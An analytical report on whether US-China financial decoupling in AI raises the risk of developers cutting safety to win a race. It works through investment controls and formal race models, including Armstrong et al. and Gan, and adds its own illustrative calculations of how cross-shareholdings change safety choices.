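# Does Financial Decoupling Between the US and Chinese AI Sectors Raise the Risk of Unsafe Racing?

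## What financial decoupling and unsafe racing mean

Financial decoupling is the shrinking of ownership and investment ties between two economies. The US and Chinese governments now both restrict AI investment between their countries. When Anthropic, the American developer of the chatbot Claude, offered shares to the public in November 2026, several banks refused orders from institutions in mainland China and Hong Kong. They cited American rules on trade in defence goods, according to Kommersant's *Anthropic закрыла IPO для инвесторов из Китая* (2026), a Russian news item that draws on Bloomberg. The Business Times' *China investors being shut out* (2026) described similar refusals in June, when SpaceX, which also develops AI, was going public. In October the US Treasury proposed to extend its outbound investment control (a rule that bans or monitors domestic investors' purchases abroad)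 to Chinese developers of any AI system, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules* (2026). China Money Network's *China Strengthens Oversight on Overseas Investments in Key Tech Sectors* (2026) reports that China blocked Meta, the owner of Facebook, from buying the AI start-up Manus.

People disagree about whether this separation makes AI development more dangerous. The concern is unsafe racing, in which developers or states cut safety work or testing to reach a capability before a rival. One view is that shared ownership discourages such racing, because someone who owns part of a rival loses less when the rival wins and so has less reason to skip tests to beat it. The opposing view is that investments also give each side a way to threaten the other. A government can freeze assets that foreigners hold on its territory, and an investor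 can withdraw money that a company has come to need. Cutting financial ties would then make each side harder to threaten, and a side that feels less threatened may be in less of a hurry.

### Money, as distinct from chips, data and people

The word "decoupling" usually covers much more than finance. Hinrich Foundation's *What is US-China decoupling?* applies it to trade, technology, investment and supply chains, and describes the process as selective, with semiconductors and digital technology among the main targets. This report needs to separate investment from the rest. When a company buys chips from abroad, neither the buyer nor the seller gains a claim on the other's profits. The same is true when two companies share a dataset or an engineer moves from one country to the other.

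Two doctoral students at the University of Manchester, writing for the Internet Governance Project in 2025, divide technological decoupling into declining research collaboration, declining dependence on the other country's science and components, and divergence between the technologies the two countries build. None of the three involves ownership. They also find that China still relies heavily on American work in the basic techniques of machine learning, while the United States relies on Chinese manufacturing in robotics. Both dependences could continue even if Americans owned no shares in Chinese AI companies.

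Different kinds of ties between the US and China have moved in opposite directions. Around 2020, financial ties were growing closer despite much talk of decoupling. China's financial services industry had been largely closed to American firms, according to Georgetown University's *Acknowledging the Limits of Decoupling*, but was now opening. Shine's *US-China financial decoupling 'not happening' despite rhetoric* gives two examples: PayPal bought 70 percent of the Chinese firm GoPay in 2019, and Goldman Sachs won approval in March 2020 to raise its share of a Chinese securities venture from 33 to 51 percent. As late as January 2024, the World Economic Forum's *Trade and Investment* (2024) described finance as the only remaining tie between the two countries as they decoupled in technology and goods trade. In October 2026, soon after the two governments had agreed to lower tariffs on $30 billion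 of goods, Beijing published draft export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, according to China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026).

The financial ties that matter for racing are claims on AI developers and on the firms that own them. National totals can mislead because they cover much more than this. For example, the World Economic Forum cites China's holding of about $902 billion in US government debt as a tie, but a Treasury bond pays the same interest whichever company builds the most capable AI model.

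Money and know-how are also harder to separate than the definition suggests. US Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) justifies the American controls partly by the "intangible benefits" that often come with American investment and help companies succeed. If investors bring useful advice and contacts along with their cash, then banning their investment may slow a Chinese developer down, whatever it does to shareholders' motives. That would widen the capability gap, the distance in development speed or ability between the leading competitor and the next. So a change in racing after an investment ban could come through either of two mechanisms, the loss of the financial stake or the loss of the investors' help.

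### Speed and corner-cutting

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) says that an actor races to artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI at least as good as the most competent humans across all cognitive domains) if the aim of getting there before others mainly drives its decisions about AI development. This definition does not mention safety, so an actor can meet it without being careless. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum separately assume that racing involves a willingness to give up some safety for competitive advantage, and their argument relies on this assumption.

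Suppose a developer needs ten more steps to reach some capability and spends two months testing at each. It could get there sooner by buying more computing power, which would speed up building without shortening the tests. Or it could cut testing to one month per step and save ten months. A rival would see a faster competitor either way, but only the shorter testing counts as unsafe racing here. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the typical case, in which a competitor announces a breakthrough and other companies respond with quick releases, cutting short their planned safety evaluations.

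Speed can do harm even when every company runs all of its tests. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would divert resources from safety research and shorten the time the world has for work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their makers intend. Researchers would have fewer months to find out what to test for, and an investor who insisted on thorough evaluations would do little about that. People disagree about how much the lost time matters. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, supporters of racing reply that alignment research advances mainly by studying more capable systems, so slower development would delay the research as well.

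The usual explanation of why speed turns into corner-cutting comes from Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. One company cuts its spending on safety and moves faster. This improves its expected place in the race and worsens everyone else's, so the others cut too. They end up in much the same positions as before, with riskier systems. Each would have preferred that all of them stay careful, but a company stays careful only if

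p·a + (1 − p)·b > p·c + (1 − p)·d

where p is the probability it gives to its rival staying careful. The payoffs are a if both are careful, b if it is careful and the rival is not, c if it cuts corners and the rival does not, and d if both cut corners. A share in the rival would raise b, because a careful company that lost to a careless one would at least collect part of the winnings.

In this argument, Askell and colleagues assume that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, though they acknowledge that latecomers sometimes do better because they can copy the leader and learn from its mistakes. They also assume that money spent on safety adds less to speed than money spent elsewhere. Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, yet they do not generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think this is most likely because regulation, liability and customers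 make safety failures expensive for the firm. Companies could also agree to keep up their safety work while still competing just as hard on research.

Researchers don't always separate speed from cutting corners on safety, which affects how to read their results. In the game used by *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a company advances 1.0 steps in a round of Safe development and 1.5 in a round of Unsafe development. Cutting safety is the only way to go faster, so we can't tell from the game what players would do if they could spend money to go faster. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), firms choose how fast to do research that could cause a disaster for all of them. Its result is about the pace of research and doesn't address how much testing goes into each step.

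### Four kinds of ownership tie

Cross-ownership means that companies or investors in one country own part of a company in the other. For example, an American AI company might own part of a Chinese competitor. Owning part of a competitor is the tie most directly relevant to racing, because the company that decides how much to test also profits if its rival does well.

Under common ownership, an outside investor, such as a fund, holds shares in several competitors. The fund may be worse off when one of its companies ruins another, but the managers who decide about testing have no stake in the rival, so they will behave differently only if the fund gets them to.

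The other distinction is how much influence an investor has. Direct investment buys influence over a company, as with the 51 percent stake that Goldman Sachs sought in its Chinese venture. Portfolio investment buys a share of the returns with little or no influence, as when a pension fund owns a small share of a listed company. Foreign holdings of Chinese stocks and bonds, many of them passive, had reached 4.2 trillion yuan (about $594 billion) around 2020, according to Shine. The distinction matters for policy because a rule can restrict one kind of investment without restricting the other. The Treasury's October proposal would exempt many financial investments, including stock purchases, according to Wiseman and Tang (2026) in the Associated Press report *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments*. It would therefore most restrict the investors best able to influence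 a Chinese developer.

A single company can also give investors a share of its profits without giving them much control. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, imagines an AGI company with several classes of shares. All classes pay out profits, but each share carries 1, 10 or 1,000 votes depending on its class. Foreigners might be free to buy shares in the class with the fewest votes. They would then have a reason to want the company to succeed but almost no influence over how it is run.

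### The restraint claim

The idea that joint ownership might prevent a race is older than the current investment rules. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) considers two nations that can either share one powerful AI system or build one each, and warns that if they cannot agree on how a shared system should behave, they may end up in an arms race that leaves both with less time for safety. Bostrom applies the idea to company shares and would let foreign governments and citizens, including rivals, buy into a leading American AGI company, perhaps up to 20 percent for any one country. He suggests that this may "on the margin" reduce their willingness to enter a risky race. This is a modest claim about a proposed arrangement far more open than any the two countries have had.

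To get from there to the claim that decoupling removes a restraint, four things must all hold:

1. The ties were large, measured against what the holders stood to gain from winning.
2. The holders prefer caution to speed.
3. The holders can influence companies or governments.
4. That influence reaches safety work, and not only decisions about war.

Owning shares in both competitors may not make an investor prefer caution. Such an investor has reason to dislike a ruinous contest between them, but may still want both to ship products quickly. Many advocates of racing also expect the winner to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate everyone else, and a Chinese shareholder in an American company that powerful might reasonably doubt that the dividends would arrive. Bostrom's proposal therefore relies on established property rights and on public promises by governments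 to respect them.

Influence matters less when the holder of a stake makes the decisions itself. A company with a large stake in its rival can act without persuading anyone, whereas a foreign fund with a few non-voting shares would have to work through managers or officials who may not listen. Most of the statistical work on economic ties between states tests the commercial peace, the thesis that trade and investment make armed conflict less likely. But two countries can stay at peace for decades while their companies skip safety tests. The race to the bottom that Askell and colleagues describe doesn't require hostile states and could happen between two firms in the same country.

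### The leverage claim

Coercive leverage is the ability to change another party's behaviour by threatening to damage or withdraw something it depends on. The claim that decoupling lowers the danger by reducing such leverage has three parts:

1. Financial ties give one side power over the other.
2. That power gets used.
3. Removing it makes the threatened side less hurried.

The first two are familiar from the literature on weaponized interdependence, the use of a central position in an economic network to cut others off or to watch them. Asia Times' *The coming US-China financial divorce* (2025), an opinion piece, presents China's cross-border payment system as an attempt to become less vulnerable to Western sanctions, which suggests that Beijing takes the danger seriously. But power over payments is different from power over AI shareholdings. Much of the American pressure on Chinese AI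 has targeted its access to chips, which would affect a Chinese developer even if it had no American investors.

The hardest part to establish is how decoupling affects governments' sense of hurry. A government that no longer fears a freeze on its assets might relax. It might equally conclude that it can now race without being punished, or see decoupling as preparation for something worse and speed up.

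The restraint claim and the leverage claim can both be true, even of the same shareholding. If a Chinese fund owns part of an American developer, the fund has a reason to want that developer to do well, and the American government can freeze the fund's shares. Bostrom's own proposal reflects this, since he suggests that the government could promise not to force foreign shareholders to sell, which would be pointless if it had no power to force them. The effect of cutting the tie would then depend on whether the restraint or the leverage was stronger, and that might differ between the fund's shares and an American firm's controlling stake in a Chinese start-up.

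No one seems to have traced a shareholding in an American or Chinese AI company through to a decision about testing, so the available evidence is indirect. Formal models predict how a stake should affect a competitor's choices, and a laboratory experiment, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), had pairs of people choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Statistics on war and the history of arms races help show how states behave, investment records show how large the financial ties were, and past episodes of coercion help show whether governments use such ties. Studies of shared ownership in other industries and the safety practice of AI companies come closest to the behaviour at issue. All the real-world evidence is hard to interpret because rivalry could drive both decoupling and racing, so the two could rise together even if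 neither affected the other. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, a country that is racing has reason to slow its competitors as well as to speed itself up, and an investment ban is one way to do that.

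## How a stake in a rival changes the choice of safety

Much of the later work on corner-cutting in AI races starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). The model includes a parameter for how much each competitor minds losing. It doesn't include shareholders, but owning part of the winner should lower that parameter, so the model can give a rough idea of how much restraint a given stake would provide.

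### The race, step by step

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, and every value between 0 and a maximum µ is equally likely. Each team then picks a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, so any increase in safety lowers the score by the same amount. The highest score wins. A team with capability 0.40 and safety 0.10 scores 0.30, which beats a more careful team with capability 0.45 and safety 0.20, which scores 0.25.

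The maximum ability, µ, determines how much ability matters compared with skimping on safety. If µ is 10, teams usually differ by several points, so the one point a team gains by dropping all its precautions rarely changes who wins. If µ is 0.5, a rival can overcome any lead by dropping all its precautions.

The winner's AI works with probability s, its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues assume that winning with an AI that works is worth 1 to the winner and that a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If the winner's AI works, each loser gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, which measures how bad a rival's victory is for a competitor, from 0 (as good as winning) to 1 (as bad as disaster). The expected payoff is therefore s for the winner and (1 − e)s for each loser.

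Now suppose that all the teams know each other's capabilities, and call the gap between the leader and the runner-up Δ. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing its place. If the leader picks safety s, the runner-up can overtake it only by going just below s − Δ. Overtaking is then worth about s − Δ to the runner-up, and staying behind is worth (1 − e)s. The two are equal when

s = Δ/e

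and this is the winner's safety level, up to a limit of 1. With a gap of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the winner's safety is 0.3, which means a 70 percent chance of disaster. If enmity is 0.5, safety doubles to 0.6. Once the gap is as large as e, the leader can afford to be completely safe.

In this derivation, the runner-up's incentive to overtake limits how safe the leader can be, and the leader's own aversion to losing plays no part. The runner-up's incentive will matter again when we consider shares.

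To get the average disaster risk, Armstrong and colleagues average over all the gaps that could arise. With n teams the average gap is µ/(n + 1), so as long as µ is no larger than e, the risk is

1 − µ/(e(n + 1))

If µ is larger than e, some gaps are wide enough for complete safety. Safety can't go above 1, so any extra width adds no safety, and the formula gains the term (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ) to account for this.

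With e = 1 and µ = 0.5, the risk is 83.3 percent for two teams and 91.7 percent for five. These figures are not forecasts, because in the model disaster is certain for a developer that takes no precautions, and no one knows what µ is for AI. The formula is more useful for comparing situations.

### What the teams know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capabilities, and for teams that know no team's capabilities, not even their own. They found that the risk is lowest when teams know no capabilities. For example, with two teams, e = 1 and µ = 2, their formulas give a risk of zero in that case, 33.3 percent if each team knows only its own capability, and 41.7 percent if all capabilities are public.

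Private knowledge of capability can be safer than public knowledge because a team that knows only its own capability skimps on safety only if it is weak, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. When capabilities are public, even a very strong leader skimps if it sees a rival close behind. Which is safer depends on enmity, though. With e = 0.5 and µ = 0.5, the risk is 66.7 percent with public knowledge and 77.8 percent with private knowledge.

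Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, later corrected this result. (An earlier version had the title *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.) They objected that in the original model the higher score always wins, however small the lead. In their version luck plays a part, and a team with performance k₁ beats a team with performance k₂ with probability

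exp(mk₁)/(exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂))

where performance is again capability minus safety, and m is the decisiveness of the race. As m grows without limit, their model turns back into the original one. At m = 6, a lead of 0.1 gives about a 65 percent chance of winning.

In the example Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with µ = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness (m) is above 6, and private knowledge is more dangerous below that. When decisiveness is lower, luck matters more, and a small cut in safety no longer guarantees victory in a close race. Rivals who know they are close therefore quickly become more careful, while teams that can't see their rivals adjust more slowly. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one and low when researchers are still searching for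 an approach that works. It isn't obvious which describes AI.

A large investor usually learns something about the company it invests in. Buying a stake in a rival could therefore change what rivals know as well as how much they mind losing.

### Giving the prize away

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) uses the race model to study a different way of sharing the prize. Under a Windfall Clause, AI developers pledge in advance to give a large part of any extreme profits to good causes. In the model, the winner gives away a fraction τ of its prize. A second parameter, the "donation enmity" w, measures how much a firm dislikes what the money is spent on. It is 0 if the firm likes the donation as much as keeping the money and 1 if the firm finds it as bad as a disaster.

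A successful winner then gets 1 − τw. A loser gets (1 − τ)(1 − e) from what the winner keeps, plus τ(1 − w) from the donations. Only the ratio between these two payoffs affects how much safety the firms choose, because making both smaller by the same factor leaves every comparison as it was. So the firms behave exactly as they would in the original race with a lower enmity:

effective enmity = e(1 − τ)/(1 − τw)

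For example, if e = 1, w = 0.4 and the firms pledge half the prize, a successful winner gets 0.8 and the loser gets 0.3, so effective enmity is 0.625. At a gap of 0.3, the winner's safety rises from 0.3 to 0.48. If the firms pledge the whole prize, effective enmity is zero and no firm has a reason to skimp on safety.

Firms may want to do this for selfish reasons. With two firms, µ = 2 and e = 0.5, Bova and colleagues find that both would gain from pledging the entire prize as long as donation enmity is no more than about 0.4. Each firm gives up possible profits but becomes much less likely to suffer a disaster. Firms are generally more willing to join as the race gets more dangerous.

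They are less sure that the winner would pay, because a firm that had just built transformative AI might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it.

### From donations to shares

None of these papers models shareholding between rivals, so what follows is this report's own illustration. Suppose that there are two sides, that each owns a share k of the other, and that e = 1, so that without the shares a loser gets nothing of value from its rival's success. With them, a successful winner keeps 1 − k of the prize and the loser gets k. Applying the same step as Bova and colleagues,

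effective enmity = 1 − k/(1 − k) = (1 − 2k)/(1 − k)

Effective enmity falls to zero when each side owns half of the other, because each side then gains the same whether it wins or loses. Smaller stakes reduce it much less, and at k = 5 percent it is still about 0.95.

So far this assumes that the loser minds missing out on money. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that enmity may also arise because two states are already bitter rivals or because the technology threatens the loser's security. They suggest that the United States would have taken fewer risks with the atomic bomb if its competitor had been Britain instead of Germany. A financial stake in the German bomb would have done little to make losing that race more acceptable to the United States.

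To allow for this, suppose that only 30 percent of the enmity is commercial and the rest is fear for security. A 20 percent stake then transfers only 6 percent of the winner's payoff to the loser (0.3 × 0.2), leaving the winner with 0.94 and the loser with 0.06. The table gives the average disaster risk when there are two teams and each knows both teams' capabilities.

| Share each side owns | Part of enmity that is commercial | Effective enmity | Risk if µ = 0.5 | Risk if µ = 2 |
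| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | all | 1.00 | 83.3% | 41.7% |
| 5% | all | 0.95 | 82.4% | 39.9% |
| 20% | all | 0.75 | 77.8% | 32.8% |
| 20% | 30% | 0.94 | 82.2% | 39.5% |

Stakes in a rival change the choice of safety in the direction the restraint claim predicts, but the effect is small unless the stakes are large and the rivalry is mostly about money. The effect is even smaller if the loser doubts that it will be paid. If it sees only an even chance of ever receiving its dividends, a 20 percent stake has the same effect as a 10 percent stake, and with µ = 0.5 the risk is about 81 percent.

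In some races, small changes in enmity hardly matter. Armstrong and colleagues count only the winner's precautions, but a losing team's unsafe tests could also cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues count both sides' precautions and find that each side then takes less care, partly because the other side gets some of the benefit of its caution. When the loser's precautions count nearly as much as the winner's, or when the race is very decisive, risk can approach its maximum while enmity is still low. In such a race, a stake that lowered enmity from 1 to 0.95 would reduce risk very little.

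What investors learn can cancel most of the benefit too. Take µ = 2 and suppose that each side at first knows only its own capability, so that the risk is 33.3 percent. If the two sides swap 20 percent stakes and learn nothing about each other, the risk falls to 25.5 percent. If the stakes also reveal each side's capability to the other, the risk is 32.8 percent, barely better than before. (This uses the original model, in which luck plays no part. In a less decisive race, the same disclosure might help.)

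#### Stakes held by one side only

Actual shareholdings need not be mutual. Suppose the runner-up owns a share k of the leader, and the leader owns none of the runner-up. The runner-up now compares s − Δ from overtaking with ks from staying behind, so the leader's safety is Δ/(1 − k). At a gap of 0.3, a 20 percent stake raises the leader's safety from 0.3 to 0.375. If instead the leader owns part of the runner-up, the leader's safety stays at Δ, because the runner-up's other owners still get nothing if they lose and are as tempted to overtake as before.

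It therefore matters which investments a government blocks. The American outbound rules restrict American stakes in Chinese developers, and in the model such stakes restrain anyone only when the Chinese developer is ahead. While an American developer leads, the stakes that would help are Chinese stakes in American companies, such as the shares in Anthropic that Chinese institutions tried to buy. Even those would help only if the buyers had some influence over a Chinese developer's decisions.

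### When the money closes the gap

A stake can also raise a rival's capability, though I have so far treated stakes only as claims on profits. Bova and colleagues describe capability as depending on a firm's "talent, money, and other resources", and investment supplies at least the money. If it goes to the runner-up, the capability gap shrinks, and a smaller gap means less safety.

Suppose the gap is 0.3 and a pair of 20 percent stakes cuts enmity from 1 to 0.75. The winner's safety rises from 0.3 to 0.3/0.75 = 0.4. Now suppose the investment also halves the gap, to 0.15. Safety is then 0.15/0.75 = 0.2, lower than the 0.3 before anyone invested.

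Since safety is the gap divided by enmity, the investment improves safety only if it reduces enmity by a larger percentage than it reduces the gap. In this example, the two effects cancel out if the gap shrinks by 25 percent. With 5 percent stakes, they cancel out if it shrinks by only about 5 percent, and with 20 percent stakes but only 30 percent of the enmity commercial, by about 6 percent. So a small stake that brought in a lot of useful money could easily make the race more dangerous, and banning it could make the race safer even though the ban would remove a restraint.

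Not every purchase has this effect. Someone who buys existing shares on a stock exchange pays the previous owner, and the company gets nothing directly. A venture capital fund that buys newly issued shares in a start-up gives the start-up money to spend. If the money goes to the leader, it widens the gap and makes the winner safer. The effect of a particular investment therefore depends on who was ahead, whether the shares were new, and whether the company could have raised the money elsewhere.

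A narrower gap isn't always more dangerous. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), two states can each use a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. When enmity is moderate or the laggard is weak, the laggard uses the technology only if it catches up, so a gap is safer. When enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable, it cuts corners on safety to have a chance of winning, and the danger falls if it draws level. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* also found that people in a laboratory race took more risks when they were behind. If the United States and China are bitter rivals and China is not far behind, money that helped a Chinese developer catch up might reduce the danger, contrary to what the simpler model implies.

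### One choice or many

In the model, each team picks its safety level once, but real developers can see what their rivals release and change course. Newer work, such as Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), looks instead at the speed of research over a longer period.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* models two profit-seeking firms that can change speed at any moment. If the risk of disaster is low, they race. If it is high enough, they can both hold back without any outside authority. In between, they may do either, depending on what each expects of the other. The threat of setting off a race can help keep both firms slow, but it works less well if a firm can hide its progress for a while, because that firm can build a lead before its rival reacts.

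It's hard to say how shareholdings would affect a race like this. A firm that owned part of its rival would gain less by speeding up, since some of its profit would come at the expense of its own investment. But it would also lose less when the rival retaliated, because it would share in the rival's gains. If the threat of retaliation keeps both firms slow, weakening it could do harm. However, an investor who could see inside the rival would make hidden progress less likely, which helps here, though not in the one-shot model.

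### A disaster that hits everyone equally

Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same payoff, zero, after a disaster. This assumption fits a catastrophe that destroys everything, and Bova and colleagues note that it could also fit a smaller one that led to a complete ban on the technology. It doesn't fit an accident that ruins only the company responsible. A rival could then gain by waiting, since the leader might fail and leave the market open.

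Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, shows how much depends on the disaster being shared. Two states are deciding when to deploy AGI. The first to deploy pays a cost I. With probability π the system is safe and produces a prize V, of which the follower gets a share S. Otherwise both states suffer a loss D. When a state compares going first with going second, the expected loss from disaster is the same either way, so it cancels out. The state prefers to go first once V reaches

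I/((1 − 2S)π)

Because D doesn't appear in this expression, making the disaster worse does not slow the race in Tan's model, but sharing the prize does. If I = 1 and π = 0.8, the threshold is 1.25 when the winner takes everything, about 2.1 when the follower gets 20 percent, and 6.25 when it gets 40 percent. With equal shares, the rush to be first disappears, as it does in the shareholding example above.

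Tan also calculates how large the follower's share must be for the states to wait until the gain covers the expected losses of both. This share is (1 − π)D/(I + 2(1 − π)D). With the same I and π, it is about 14 percent if D = 1, 40 percent if D = 10 and 49 percent if D = 100. A small stake might therefore be enough if the potential disaster is modest, but the two sides would need nearly equal shares of the prize for the catastrophes that worry people most.

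Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, are more hopeful about the effect of fearing a disaster. They allow a disaster to be far worse than losing, whereas Armstrong and colleagues consider only cases where the gap between the two is no larger than the value of winning. Each state either races, with a 15 percent chance of disaster, or pauses. If both fear disaster enough, both pause. Racing is hardest to avoid when the two are nearly level, and in some cases the leader pauses while the laggard races on. A smaller advantage for the winner makes a joint pause easier to sustain, so a stake in the rival could help here too.

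The two papers differ mainly in the options states have. In Tan's paper, states are already racing and choose between going first and being beaten, while in Roussel and colleagues' paper, both states can stop. I find it plausible that the fear of disaster matters early on but stops mattering once each side is convinced that the other will deploy regardless.

Even in Tan's model, the disaster stops cancelling out of a state's decision if the state thinks it is the safer developer. Suppose it puts its own chance of building a safe system at 80 percent and its rival's at 70 percent, and D is ten times I. It would then deploy first even if the prize were worth nothing, to stop the rival from doing so. Owning part of the rival wouldn't change this choice, because its motive isn't profit.

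### Who holds the stake and who decides

In all these models, whoever chooses the safety level also collects the prize. When an outside fund, rather than the managers, holds the stake in the rival, the managers' own enmity does not change.

Some managers might still give a little weight to the fund's other investments. If they counted its gains from the rival at a tenth of their value, a 20 percent stake would have the same effect as a 2 percent stake. With µ = 0.5, the disaster risk would be 83.0 percent, compared with 77.8 percent if the owners decided for themselves and 83.3 percent with no stake. Bostrom's suggested limit of 20 percent for any one country's holding in an AGI company could therefore affect the risk quite differently depending on who bought the shares.

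Financial stakes influence governments even less directly. Dividends go to citizens and funds, while the officials who decide whether to hurry a national project may care mostly about security, and owning shares in a rival doesn't reduce that part of enmity. A state that owned the shares would receive the money, but it would still have to care more about the money than about being second for the stake to change its decision.

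To affect the winner's choice of safety, a stake also has to link the top two teams, because that choice depends on the gap between them. If both teams are American, the runner-up can be just as tempted to overtake whether or not Chinese investors own part of the leader, and a ban on investment between the two countries would not change how much safety the winner chooses.

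## Models of pace and a laboratory test of falling behind

Unlike Armstrong and colleagues' model, Li Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* holds safety work fixed and looks at how fast developers go. Gan compares three labs that race with three that share the pace that maximizes their combined value, which is close to the pace a common owner would want.

### Why three labs race

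Gan follows the labs through a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab devotes a constant share of its computing power to making its models more capable, 5 percent to safety research, and the rest to serving customers. Safety knowledge accumulates each month, so a slower lab knows more about how to handle each dangerous level of capability when it gets there, but it also spends longer at that level. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out the value of all three.

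Finishing early improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize worth half of the industry's total value. A lab that is a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other wins 55 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time when all three are level.

A lab will accept another month of delay only if the month removes enough danger. Gan measures this by the fall in cumulative hazard, which is roughly the monthly chances of catastrophe added together. A racing lab wants a reduction of about 8.3 percentage points per month of delay, which has three parts:

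- 0.25 because the lab prefers to have its profits sooner
- 0.50 because two thirds of the loss from a catastrophe falls on the other labs
- 7.5 because delay lowers its chance of winning the prize

If someone chose one pace for all three labs to maximize their combined payoff, only the 0.25 would remain, because one of the labs would win the prize at any pace and the losses of all three would count.

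| Case | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Prize cut from a half to a quarter of industry value | 8.4% | 29 months | 48.7% |
| Speed has no effect on who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One pace for all three, set to maximize their joint payoff | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

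The racing figures are inputs to the model. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI forecasts, and then adjusted the strength of the contest until the labs raced at that speed. The model's contribution is the difference between the race and the other cases. Much of the benefit of a joint pace depends on very long delays. If the joint pace can add at most 12 months, the chance of catastrophe falls only to 47 percent.

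### From a joint pace to shared ownership

The joint pace can be read as the choice of a single common owner, who would collect the prize whichever lab won and bear the whole loss from a catastrophe. This is the report's own interpretation, as Gan doesn't discuss shareholders.

The same reasoning extends to partial stakes. Suppose each lab owns a share k of each of the other two. A lab that speeds up keeps 1 − 2k of what it gains in expected prize money, and through its shares it bears k of what its rivals lose. The prize is fixed, so the rivals lose exactly what the lab gains, and the net reward is 1 − 3k times what it was. The lab also keeps only 1 − 2k of the benefit of earning its own profits sooner. The reduction in hazard that it wants for a month's delay is therefore

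7.5(1 − 3k) + 0.75(1 − 2k)

When k is one third, each lab owns an equal share of all three labs and the formula gives 0.25, the same as for the joint pace. When k is about 16 percent, it gives 4.5, the same as when Gan cuts the prize to a quarter of industry value. Stakes of that size would therefore lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 49 percent. Stakes of 6 percent would lower it to about 66 percent.

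These effects are much larger than in the enmity model, where a pair of 20 percent stakes lowered the risk by less than 10 percentage points. The difference comes from how sharply Gan's labs respond to incentives. As research rises from 25 to 50 percent, the hazard removed by a month of delay rises only from 6.8 to 8.3 points, so a small change in what labs demand produces a large change in pace. It's hard to know whether real labs are nearly this sensitive.

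The calculation also assumes that every lab holds stakes in every other. When only one lab slows to the joint pace, its rivals cut the share of computing power they devote to research from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. This drop is about a quarter of the reduction when all three slow down, so a stake that restrained only one developer would reduce the risk much less than the formula implies.

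#### If the danger is smaller

Gan repeats the exercise with a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, which the joint pace lowers to 3.8 percent. Removing the contest for the prize then closes 69 percent of the gap between racing and the joint pace, compared with 91 percent in the main case. If each lab already counts all the harm its own research does, removing the contest closes only 20 percent of the gap, compared with 39 percent in the main case. Sharing the prize matters less when the danger is smaller because the prize accounts for less of the racing.

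If the risk is below about 11.8 percent, the labs would put more than half of their computing power into research even if there were no prize. Surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5 to 10 percent, although Gan points out that the risk from a full-speed takeoff should be higher than these general estimates. If the people running the labs believe the risk is that low, sharing only the prize would do little to slow them. A single owner would still go slower, because it would count the losses at every lab.

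Gan lists several limits of the model. Labs can't change their research share over time, and money from customers doesn't affect their choices. Computing power grows at a fixed rate, safety learning doesn't grow with total computing power, and the numbers are illustrative. The most serious limit for studying unsafe racing is that labs don't choose how much safety work to do. When Gan imposes a 25 percent safety share on all labs, they race faster in response, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 53.6 percent.

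### Slowing down when the rival may not

Gan's labs choose a pace once, whereas the two firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, can keep changing theirs. The danger depends on how far the leading firm is ahead of a safety threshold, which rises at a steady speed g, where 1 is the fastest that a firm can develop. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. For the hazard of racing, expressed as one constant rate, there are two important boundaries:

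- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms can't sustain a slow pace.
- Above (1 − g)α, racing all the time is no longer an equilibrium.

In one of their examples, α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, so the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. The hazard is 0.9, between these boundaries, so the firms might either race or keep to a slow pace. Both would be better off going slowly. But a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing gets a payoff of 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if it races too.

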